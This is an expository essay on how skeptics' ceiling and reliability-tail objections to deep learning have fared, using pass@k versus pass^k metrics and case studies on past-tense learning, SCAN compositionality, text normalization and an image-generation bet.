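# Skeptics' predictions about deep learning: performance ceilings and reliability failures

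## Two kinds of objection and how to tell them apart

Deep learning is a way of making software that learns a skill from examples, whereas older methods relied on rules that programmers wrote. The software is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

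A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In the 2022 episode *Yann LeCun* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun, a pioneer of the field and then chief AI scientist at Meta, explained the idea using a sentence about a cat chasing something in a kitchen, where the network has to predict the missing word. The network gives every word in its dictionary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of words that fit, such as "mouse". The original text already contains the missing word, so nobody has to label it. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and to reason.

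Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters, often with little change to the design. Researchers track the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing systems. One well-known benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The system assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and its score is the share it gets right.

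Deep learning replaced other methods, and many of its critics came from the fields that had developed those methods. LeCun described the same sequence in character recognition, speech recognition, computer vision and translation. People first coded their knowledge of the subject by hand, then added a small machine learning component, and eventually trained one network to go from raw input to final output. As late as the mid-2000s, hand-designed methods were still better at recognizing cars or faces because the data sets were small. Neural networks overtook them with the help of bigger data sets and graphics processors.

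Symbolic AI researchers, who wrote knowledge down as explicit rules and logic, lost ground this way, as did linguists who wrote grammars and roboticists who derived their controllers from hand-built physical models. Cognitive scientists objected for a related reason, since many of them thought a mind needs some structure from the start and cannot learn everything from data. The essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* recalls an old quip that a speech recognizer improved every time its owner fired a linguist. It also describes how deep learning researchers, who had heard for decades about things neural networks could not do and had proved those claims false, came to treat each new warning as another outsider's mistake. The critics had a professional stake in the dispute, but they also knew better than most people where the hard cases were.

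### What the critics claimed

A *ceiling objection* is a claim that a learned system cannot reach a stated level of performance, either ever or without a different kind of method. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made one in January 2018 when he wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all mental work. People inside deep learning make such claims too. In a conversation that Gamble published as *AI for the Real World*, LeCun said of language models and everyday tasks that need common sense and planning, "they're just never going to get there".

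A *reliability-tail objection*, or tail objection for short, is a claim that a learned system will keep failing in rare, hostile or many-step cases, even if it performs well on average. Marcus gave an early example at a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on November 15, 2017. MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017) paraphrases him as saying that 80 percent accuracy may be acceptable for advertising or recommendation engines, but not for medical diagnosis or autonomous vehicles. Marcus accepts the average here but disputes its worth. The same error rate can do much more harm in diagnosis, where a missed tumor may kill a patient, than in advertising, where an irrelevant advertisement does almost none.

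Marcus later raised the figure without changing the argument. In a 2018 book of interviews published by Packt, he allowed that more data might bring a system to 99.99 percent accuracy in Manhattan traffic, but said, "if you do the numbers on that, that's much worse than humans." It is unclear from the quotation what the percentage measures. If it is the share of individual decisions the system gets right, a car would get through 10,000 independent decisions without an error only about 37 percent of the time.

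### Average, best and worst performance

Let *p* be the chance that a system succeeds at a given task on a single attempt. *Average accuracy* is the mean of *p* over all the tasks in a benchmark. Most leaderboards report average accuracy, but it isn't enough to settle either kind of objection.

Now let the system try the same task *k* times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every one of them fails is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

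pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k

Programmers have long used pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, because a developer can run several candidate programs through tests and keep the one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, for customer-service agents, language models that look up records and change orders on a customer's behalf. The stricter measure suits this work because a customer whose refund goes wrong gets no benefit from four other attempts that would have gone right.

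With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, at least one success is almost certain, at 0.99999. Five successes in a row have a chance of only 0.59. Other values of *p* give the following:

| Success on one attempt (p) | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | above 0.999999 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | above 0.999999 | 0.995 |

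Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives a question for each end of this scale. Developers of a new agent ask, "Can we do this at all?" Once the agent does well, they keep the same tasks and ask, "Can we still do this reliably?" According to *Claw-Eval* (2026), a large gap between the two measures indicates that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that evaluators have to compute pass@k or pass^k for each task before averaging, because putting the benchmark's average into the formula generally gives a different number. Suppose that two systems both average 90 percent on ten tasks. The first succeeds 90 percent of the time on each task, while the second always succeeds on nine and always fails the tenth. The first has a pass@5 of 0.99999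 and a pass^5 of 0.59, while both figures are exactly 0.90 for the second. Consistent failure on one task would fit a ceiling objection, and occasional failure on every task would fit a tail objection. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, likewise complain that accuracy scores cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

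Real agents fall somewhere between. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed about 61 percent of their retail tasks on one attempt. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight of eight attempts at a task about 2 percent of the time. It did so about 25 percent of the time, so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

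Nobody observes *p* directly. Evaluators run a task *n* times, count *c* successes and estimate. The obvious method, putting *c*/*n* into the formulas, is slightly off: it makes pass@k too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed, and pass^k too high. The standard remedy looks at every possible group of *k* attempts among the *n* and counts the share of groups that contain at least one success, or nothing but successes. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of such groups, the estimates are

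pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A system with 18 successes in 20 attempts thus gets a pass^5 of 0.55, a little under the 0.59 that the shortcut gives.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 attempts on each of 507 business tasks. Results from 20 attempts can still depend a good deal on luck. A system that fails one time in ten will succeed on all 20 attempts about 12 percent of the time, so a perfect record does not prove a failure rate of zero. Likewise, 20 failures in a row do not prove that success is impossible.

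Both formulas also assume independent attempts at an unchanged task. That assumption breaks down when someone is looking for the input that makes the system fail, and critics who have such an opponent in mind need a different measure. *Worst-case accuracy* starts from a set of permitted changes to each input, changes that should leave the right answer as it was. The set might contain every rewording of a question that keeps its meaning, or every alteration of a photograph too faint for a person to notice. The system gets credit for an item only if it answers correctly under all the permitted changes:

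worst-case accuracy = the share of items on which the system is right for every permitted version

A system tested on 100 questions, each in ten permitted wordings, gets 900 of the 1,000 versions right. Its average accuracy is 90 percent. If the 100 errors all fall on the same ten questions, its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in every wording, is also 90 percent. If the system instead gets exactly one wording of each question wrong, its worst-case accuracy is zero, and an opponent who can find those wordings can make it fail on every question.

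Many robustness tests are gentler than this. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions to agents and divided the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the original accuracy, capping the result at 1. This ratio, averaged over rewordings, measures how well an agent handles ordinary variation among users. The study deliberately excluded hostile attacks.

### Sorting the mixed cases

Many real objections have the form "neural networks cannot *reliably* do X", which could be either kind. The speaker may mean that networks lack the ability and that an occasional success is a fluke or a memorized answer, or that they have the ability but fail too often to be useful. The claim is usually a ceiling objection if a single success would refute it, and a tail objection if only a low failure rate would.

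The rule sometimes classifies an objection differently than its wording suggests. Marcus's remark about Manhattan traffic is a tail objection, because only a long record with very few crashes could refute it. It sounds like a ceiling objection because he mentions a level of accuracy and doubts that more data will reach the level that driving requires. LeCun's remarks to Gamble include both kinds of objection. One well-planned everyday errand, of a sort that a language model could not have copied, would be evidence against "never going to get there". But in the same conversation LeCun also called systems that can predict the consequences of their actions "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable", and answering that claim would require counting failures.

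A "single success" must be one that luck could not plausibly produce and that the training data did not contain. A random guesser with ten tries at a four-option question gets it right at least once 94 percent of the time, so a high pass@10 on a multiple-choice test proves very little. Both sides must also agree beforehand on what counts as success. Marcus's claim about artificial general intelligence is a ceiling objection by the rule, but it is hard to score because people disagree about what would count as reaching that goal.

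One of the clearest cases that mixes both objections comes from engineers who had built the older kind of system. Text normalization is the step in which speech software turns written symbols into speakable words, so that "150lb" becomes "one hundred fifty pounds". In *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, Sproat and Jaitly (2016) trained recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, on a corpus that included 1.1 billion words of English. Some of the networks had very good overall accuracy but occasionally read "£900" as nine hundred euros, a mistake that Google's hand-built system would never make. Sproat and Jaitly said that large amounts of annotated data and a general-purpose network would not be enough to solve the problem, though they did not call it intractable for neural networks. That is a ceiling objection to one approach. Their main complaint, however, was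 that a system that was right nearly all the time still made rare and badly misleading errors, and more examples of correctly read prices would not have answered that complaint.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that ceiling objections usually proved wrong as models got larger, while tail objections continued to hold. Rabanser and colleagues give some reason to take it seriously. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

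Part of this pattern would follow from arithmetic alone. When *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, pass@5 rises from 0.41 to 0.97, but pass^5 reaches only 0.03. A steadily improving system will therefore succeed once on a given task long before it succeeds every time. A tail objection that holds today may describe a lasting weakness, or one that further improvement will soon remove. Telling which requires looking at how quickly the failure rate drops as models grow and how low it must go for the job in question. The burden of proof is also unequal, because a single good example can refute a ceiling objection but not a tail objection.

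A ceiling objection would count against the hypothesis if strong current models still failed after many attempts at a task that someone has shown to be solvable. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model scores zero over a hundred attempts, the cause is usually a broken task, not an incapable agent.

A tail objection that scaling removed would also count against this distinction, and text normalization comes close to supplying one. In 2022 Sproat challenged the field to eliminate what he called unrecoverable errors, in which the system replaces the correct reading with a different one. Zhang, Bartley and colleagues responded in *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023) by testing OpenAI's GPT-4 on 7,551 sentences. GPT-4 was more accurate overall than Google's hand-built system, at 98.6 percent against 97.7, but it did worse by Sproat's standard, with nine unrecoverable errors to the older system's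 one. Zhang and colleagues considered nine negligible, noting that some of them still let a listener guess the original.

Three years later, Sproat revisited the question with Li in *Last Words* (Li and Sproat, 2026). They concentrated on number names, the part of the problem Sproat had singled out in 2022. They invented six languages with different rules for building number words, so that no model could have seen the answers. They showed each model a few dozen examples and had it name 500 other numbers below one million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages, and Li and Sproat traced its apparent errors in the other two to bugs in their own setup. They concluded that the problem was solved, at least for what they had tested.

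This is strong evidence against the hypothesis from an unlikely source, though its strength depends on the size of the test. A system with GPT-4's error rate, nine in 7,551 sentences or about 0.12 percent, would make no mistakes on 500 items about 55 percent of the time. Li and Sproat used the same 500 numbers for all six languages, so the six runs amount to fewer than 3,000 independent trials. They concede that nobody can check every number and that neural models tend to make errors in unpredictable places. Their comparison also does not separate the effect of a larger model from that of other changes in training, and it omits the prices, dates and abbreviations that made up the rest of the original challenge.

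## Verb endings and new combinations of words, 1986 to the present

Number names are a hard test because a system has to combine familiar parts in new ways. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization, and their argument about whether neural networks could have it began with English verbs, long before large language models existed.

### A network without rules

Most English verbs form the past tense by a rule (*walk*, *walked*), but many of the most common do not (*go*, *went*). Young children often start with the correct *went*, then say *goed* or *wented* for a while, and later return to *went*. They can also add *-ed* to new verbs. A child who learns the made-up verb *rick* will tend to say that someone *ricked*. Many psychologists took this as good evidence that the child had learned a rule.

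Rumelhart and McClelland proposed in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) that behavior can follow a rule without any rule in the mechanism behind it. They compared language to a honeycomb, which gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing against each other, even though the wax contains no description of the pattern.

To support this, they built a small network with 460 input units, 460 output units and a connection from every input to every output. Each unit stood for a combination of three sound features, one from a sound in the word and one from each of the sounds next to it. A verb switched on the input units that matched it, and each output unit then switched on or off with a probability that depended on the total strength of its connections from the active inputs. The training procedure slightly strengthened those connections if the output unit was off when it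 should have been on, and weakened them if it was on when it should have been off.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, most of them regular. Soon afterward, the network began putting regular endings on irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children do. By the end of training, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

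The harder test used 86 verbs that the network had never seen, 72 of them regular. The network could produce several candidate past tenses for each verb, and Rumelhart and McClelland counted those above a certain strength. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was the only candidate. For 12 it appeared alongside a wrong one, for six every candidate was wrong, and for the last six no candidate was strong enough to count. The errors included *membled* for *mailed* and *toureder* for *toured*. Rumelhart and McClelland were not troubled by this, since children in an earlier study had produced the regular past of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time.

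### Why Pinker and Prince thought it failed

Two years later Pinker and Prince examined the model in detail in *On Language and Connectionism*. (Connectionism is the program of explaining the mind with networks of simple units.) They counted a verb as a failure unless the correct form was the only candidate, which made 24 failures in 72, or 33 percent. If a correct form alongside a wrong one counts as a success, the failure rate drops to 17 percent. Even that would be strange for an adult speaker of English. The six verbs for which the model produced no candidate included *jump* and *pump*.

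Pinker and Prince traced these failures to the network's design. The regular rule adds an ending to a verb stem, whatever sounds the stem contains. Such a rule needs a variable, a symbol that can stand for any stem. The network had only connections between particular sound features, so its response to a new verb depended on how much that verb resembled the ones in training. If the resemblance was weak, or the verb resembled others with different endings, no candidate became strong enough. Resemblance could also cause errors, as when the network gave *slept* as the past of *slip*, presumably because of *sleep*.

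Other problems came from how the network coded words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both break up into the same set of three-sound pieces, so no amount of training could have taught the network to tell them apart. It also could not give different past tenses to *ring* and *wring*, which sound the same. It could have learned to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, although no human language has such a rule.

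They also disputed the network's resemblance to children. Its errors on irregular verbs began when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20 to 80 percent. In transcripts of children's speech, that share stayed near half before and after such errors began.

Several of these are ceiling objections, and they were right about the 1986 network. Pinker and Prince were more careful about networks in general. They knew that researchers were already building networks with extra layers between input and output, and did not doubt that such a network could carry out rules. But they said it might then merely implement the rules, which would still be the explanation. A later network that got every verb right would therefore resolve their complaints about performance but leave the question about rules open.

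### The argument from systematicity

Also in 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a more general argument that did not depend on how well any particular network performed. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Mental abilities come in related groups like this, a property that Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity.
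2. If thoughts have parts, systematicity is what one would expect. The two thoughts consist of the same parts, and the same rules of combination produce both.
3. In a connectionist network, the unit for one thought has no parts in common with the unit for the other. The researcher's labels for the two units may share words, but the network contains only units and connections.
4. A network could therefore have one of these thoughts and lack the other. Such gaps should be normal in networks, and people do not have them.
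5. A researcher could build a network that happened to have no gaps, but would still have to explain why every mind turns out that way. The only known mechanism that guarantees it is a system of structured symbols. A network that implemented such a system would be a theory of the hardware and not of thought.

They use a phrase book as a comparison. A tourist can memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

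Chater and Oaksford (1990) gave an early reply to step 3 in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*. They pointed to numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks, so a lack of structure could not be what separated the two camps. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already answered this in step 5, which counts a network with the right structure as an implementation of their own theory. This makes their argument very hard to refute with a test score. But the argument also implies that networks nobody has given such a structure will have many gaps in their abilities. Refuting that prediction would take a long record with very few gaps, not one correct answer to a new combination. By the rule for sorting mixed cases, it is therefore a tail objection, even though it sounds like a claim about what networks can never do.

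### The past tense, thirty years on

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, revisited the past-tense problem with an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation. One recurrent network reads the sounds of the verb in order, and a second produces the past tense one sound at a time, using the stored input at each step. Because the order of the sounds is preserved, *albal* and *albalbal* no longer have the same representation. The network also learns its own representation of the sounds, whereas Rumelhart and McClelland had designed theirs by hand.

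Kirov and Cotterell concluded that such networks learn the correct generalizations and apply them to new verbs, and that this resolves most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. They chose not to address whether the network uses rules. Its internal computations were opaque, so they couldn't tell whether it handled regular and irregular verbs by separate routes.

The improvement came more from the new design than from scale. The training set had about 4,000 verbs, roughly ten times as many as in 1986 but tiny compared with the training sets of later language models. More verbs would not have helped the old network tell apart words that its coding made identical.

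Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network treated invented verbs much as people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, accepted the accuracy results but doubted this resemblance, because the evidence came from a single trained network. They trained 20 networks of the same design, ten on each of two sets of verbs. The ten networks in each group differed only in their random starting values. All 20 did well on real verbs, and average accuracy on the training verbs was 99.8 percent for one set and 99.5 percent for the other. These averages were close to the maximum possible, which was below 100 percent because some verbs have two past tenses.

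Corkery and colleagues then compared the networks with people who had supplied past tenses for invented verbs such as *spling* and *scride*. They ranked the forms by the share of people who produced each one and by the probability the network gave it, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Depending on the network, agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular forms. Kirov and Cotterell's published figures were at the high end.

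The measure might have caused some of this spread. The networks usually put more than 98 percent of the probability on one form, so tiny differences in the remaining probability could change the ranking. Corkery and colleagues therefore also tested whether a network's top five forms for a verb included all the past tenses that earlier researchers had suggested for it. The networks passed this test for between 29 and 47 percent of the verbs. For the invented verb *nold*, one network correctly put nearly all its probability on *nolded*, but it ranked the odd *neelded* third and left the plausible *nold* out of its top five.

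Perhaps each network should count as one person, so that only the group's answers need to resemble people's. Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks and pooled their answers, but these still matched people's answers less closely than an older rule-based model's did.

The objection that survived is to networks of this type as models of human speakers, which is separate from whether they make mistakes. Calling it a tail objection would be a stretch. The networks nearly always agreed on their first choice, which was usually the regular form, and disagreed mostly about their second. A person who wanted the past tense of a verb would hardly notice the difference between them.

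The human answers were also a problem for Pinker's side. Pinker and colleagues had come to believe that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, this theory predicts that the regular ending applies uniformly, whatever the verb sounds like. But people in the experiment treated invented verbs differently depending on which patterns among real verbs the invented ones fitted. The rule-based model that beat the networks had many overlapping rules, each with its own confidence score, so it differed considerably from a single rule that ignores the sounds of the stem. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, had already found it unclear which side had won, although researchers studying language had by then adopted many of the network's core ideas.

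### SCAN

Lake and Baroni turned the systematicity argument into a test that a network could pass or fail. Their benchmark SCAN, introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), consists of about 20,000 commands in a very simple form of English, each with a sequence of actions as the correct answer. The command "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over:

RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

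When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random into training and test sets, their recurrent networks got 99.8 percent of the test commands right. They then tried harder divisions. In one, the training set contained "jump" only as a command by itself, but it contained other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice". The test set contained combinations such as "jump twice", and the best network failed on about 99 percent of them. In another, the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, and the best network failed on about 79 percent.

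A person who learns a new verb can immediately combine it with other words. Lake and Baroni wrote that this ability was "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks", and suggested that this was partly why networks needed such large training sets. They did not say that networks would always lack the ability, and they hoped that networks with it would improve machine translation.

Later tests of other designs found gaps closer to those Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted. Convolutional networks, which process neighboring parts of a sequence together, did better than recurrent ones on new combinations. But according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors were not systematic, which indicated that the networks had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) warned that very simple models could do well on the SCAN benchmark without compositional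 generalization, so a high score is not proof of it.

### Two ways to solve it

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google nearly eliminated the errors on long sequences without training a new network. Their method, described in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changes only the prompt, the text the model receives. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to break a long command into shorter ones. The model translates the shortest piece first, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next piece.

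With 14 worked translations, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 99.7 percent of the long commands right. The same model got about 16 percent when the examples showed intermediate reasoning but did not break the command up in this way. The prompt clearly made the difference, but the result also depended on a capable model. An earlier version, given the same examples, got only about 61 percent.

SCAN had been public for years, so its answers may have been in the training data, but memorized answers should have helped under the other prompt as well. A better objection is that the researchers supplied much of the structure. Their examples showed where to cut a command, and the model wrote repeated actions in a shorthand that a separate program expanded. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say that part of the symbol system was in the prompt. Still, the model had to apply the pieces correctly in combinations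 missing from the prompt, and it nearly always did.

Lake and Baroni took a different approach in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used meta-learning, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. The words' meanings changed from problem to problem, so the network couldn't rely on meanings it had memorized earlier. It had to work out the new ones from a few examples and then use the words in new combinations.

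The specially trained network had an error rate of 0.22 percent or lower on three SCAN tests of new combinations, including the one with "jump". A network of the same design without this training made at least seven times as many errors. But the specially trained network failed every time on longer sequences.

This partly answers the demand in step 5 for a mechanism. Lake and Baroni found a kind of practice that made an ordinary network systematic without a built-in symbol system, and people may get similar practice when they learn to speak. But the network became systematic only in the way it had practiced. It could put a new word into a familiar pattern but could not extend the pattern, which a system with explicit rules would do without further training.

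### Whether current models still fail

Several papers from 2026 describe the problem as unsolved. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites a finding that even state-of-the-art language models cannot generalize in this way. It proposes rewarding a model for getting a whole sequence right, rather than for each word or symbol separately, as is usual in training. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the ability limited and says that models can have the relevant pieces of knowledge but fail to combine them in puzzles and question answering. However, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) lists several studies in which prompting a model to reason in steps improved its results. These remarks all summarize earlier studies, so they are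 weak evidence about the newest models.

Li and Sproat's experiment with invented number words is better evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 passed it, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Neither model had special training for the task, so general improvement seems to have been enough, whether or not that improvement came from scale. But success with number names does not guarantee success with long chains of reasoning or with pictures of several objects.

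The case therefore fits the hypothesis badly in two ways. First, the ceiling that Pinker and Prince found in the 1986 network was real, and a different design removed it, which a larger version of the same network could not have done. Second, the prediction that networks would keep failing on new combinations, a tail objection by the sorting rule, did not hold up on the benchmark built to test it, but most of the improvement there came from a better prompt and a special form of training, whereas the hypothesis implies that it would come from scaling.

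## A bet on pictures with several specified parts, 2022 to 2025

Programs that draw pictures from written prompts also have to combine familiar parts in new ways. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at this. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. The pictures contained most of the shapes and colors, but the program did not put them together as he had described.

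Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such mistakes. A commenter named Vitor called this naive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Vitor thought that the program failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that language models had the same weakness, since they did well only on vague requests such as poems. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," Vitor wrote, meaning roughly that it would be as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. Vitor offered to bet on this claim of a performance ceiling.

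### The terms

They bet $100 on the best image generator available on June 1, 2025, which Alexander would choose. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* lists the five prompts, which asked for:

1. a stained glass scene in a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
2. an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat in a top hat
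3. digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
5. pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The program would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. Some image generators would not draw people, so robots could replace people in the prompts.

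Each prompt was a pass@10 test, meaning that one correct picture in ten attempts was enough. Such a test suits a claim about a performance ceiling, but it requires very little reliability. If a program draws a correct picture one time in ten on every prompt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of passing any one prompt and a 77 percent chance of passing at least three and winning the bet.

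### Three years of results

DALL-E 2 passed none of the five prompts in June 2022. Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts.

Many readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI systems, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine of the ten approved of the best cat picture. They split evenly on the best llama picture, partly over whether a globe at the animal's rear end was a bell. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI also showed people some of the pictures and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed that the llama had a bell on its tail. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

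In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer programs, Midjourney and DALL-E 3. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures was correct. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures were correct, as were two of its ten farmer pictures, and the rules of the bet counted both prompts equally as passes. DALL-E 3 produced no correct pictures for the other three prompts.

In December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 produced some pictures that Alexander would have scored three out of five, with the bell finally on the llama's tail. He could not reach Surge AI for a second opinion, so he let the bet run to its end date. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

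Five first-try successes are much more than the bet required, but they are weak evidence of reliability. A program that succeeds only 55 percent of the time would get five in a row about one time in 20.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from scale. In 2022 Alexander predicted that a bigger DALL-E, "otherwise basically no different," would solve these problems. DALL-E 2 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. GPT-4o is a language model that also generates images, piece by piece, much as it produces text. Image generators passed Vitor's ceiling within three years, as the hypothesis would predict, but GPT-4o differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size.

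### Marcus's reply

Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* a day after Alexander announced the result. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2. But he objected to the larger claim that AI had mastered composition in images, which he thought Alexander had slipped in with his claim to have won the bet.

Marcus also questioned the five prompts as evidence. They had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers can pay contractors to produce similar examples for any well-known failure. A correct picture is little evidence of how the program produced it, because different mechanisms can give the same output. If a program succeeds on prompts people have discussed but fails on new ones, he argued, its ability is far from robust, and a test with only the discussed prompts will not detect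 this.

Marcus then asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, from left to right: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found about half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. He blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models) and predicted that people would still find such failures easily at the end of 2027.

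Contamination probably does not explain most of the improvement. Marcus reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scene that was not one of the five prompts, in which a scientist in a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten altered two of Marcus's 2022 examples. ChatGPT correctly drew a new arrangement of colored blocks, and it also drew a horse riding a cowboy, a variant of Marcus's horse riding an astronaut. But it made many mistakes on a more recent prompt of Marcus's, about a left-handed woman whose watch shows 3:20.

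Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who often writes with Marcus, also made a small before-and-after comparison. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) repeated 17 prompts from his earlier tests, such as a rabbit with human ears and a violin without a bridge. ChatGPT had three tries at each, and Davis told it what was wrong after each failure. It failed 11 of the prompts in November 2024 and four in July 2025, when it also failed a new prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible. Davis had written about the 17 prompts before, so contamination may have helped here too, but his tests involved many unusual objects that nobody had bet on.

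Marcus's main complaint is a tail objection. About two weeks earlier, he had reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. He acknowledged that users can often get the picture they want by rewording the prompt, but said "you can't count on the system to correctly interpret any given prompt". Only a low failure rate on new prompts would answer this objection. His explanation for the failures is closer to a ceiling objection, because if the limitations are inherent in language models, better models of the same kind will always have them.

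Alexander had not disputed the tail objection. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4, then unreleased, to find many failures of reasoning. Alexander declined in a reply on Astral Codex Ten because he agreed that they would. Marcus had accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. They disagreed about whether this improvement would stop short of human ability. Alexander saw no reason it would, and gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 some deep learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

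### Why longer prompts are harder

When Alexander announced that he had won, he included a GPT-4o picture that was close to what he had asked for but not quite right. He had asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. Readers pointed out that the shoulder under the raven was not properly connected to the fox, and argued over whether the ball was red or orange.

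Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long description once and tries to hold all of it in working memory, which has room for only a little information at a time. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that the comparison is awkward because the program can access the prompt throughout. He expected the problem to go away once models could plan, by drawing part of a picture, checking it against the prompt and then drawing the rest.

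A simpler explanation is that each added detail is another chance to make a mistake, so longer prompts would fail more often even if the program handled each detail as well as it does in a short prompt. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) makes it possible to compare the two explanations. It tested image generators on simple scenes with three to nine colored cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt gave the number of objects and added one, three or six requirements, for example that every cube must have a sphere behind it. Two of the researchers checked the pictures by hand. The last column below shows what Google's model would have scored if it had met each requirement independently, at its success rate for prompts with a single requirement.

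| Requirements | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | Gemini-3-Pro-Image, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 48% | 61% |
| 6 | 0% | 20% | 37% |

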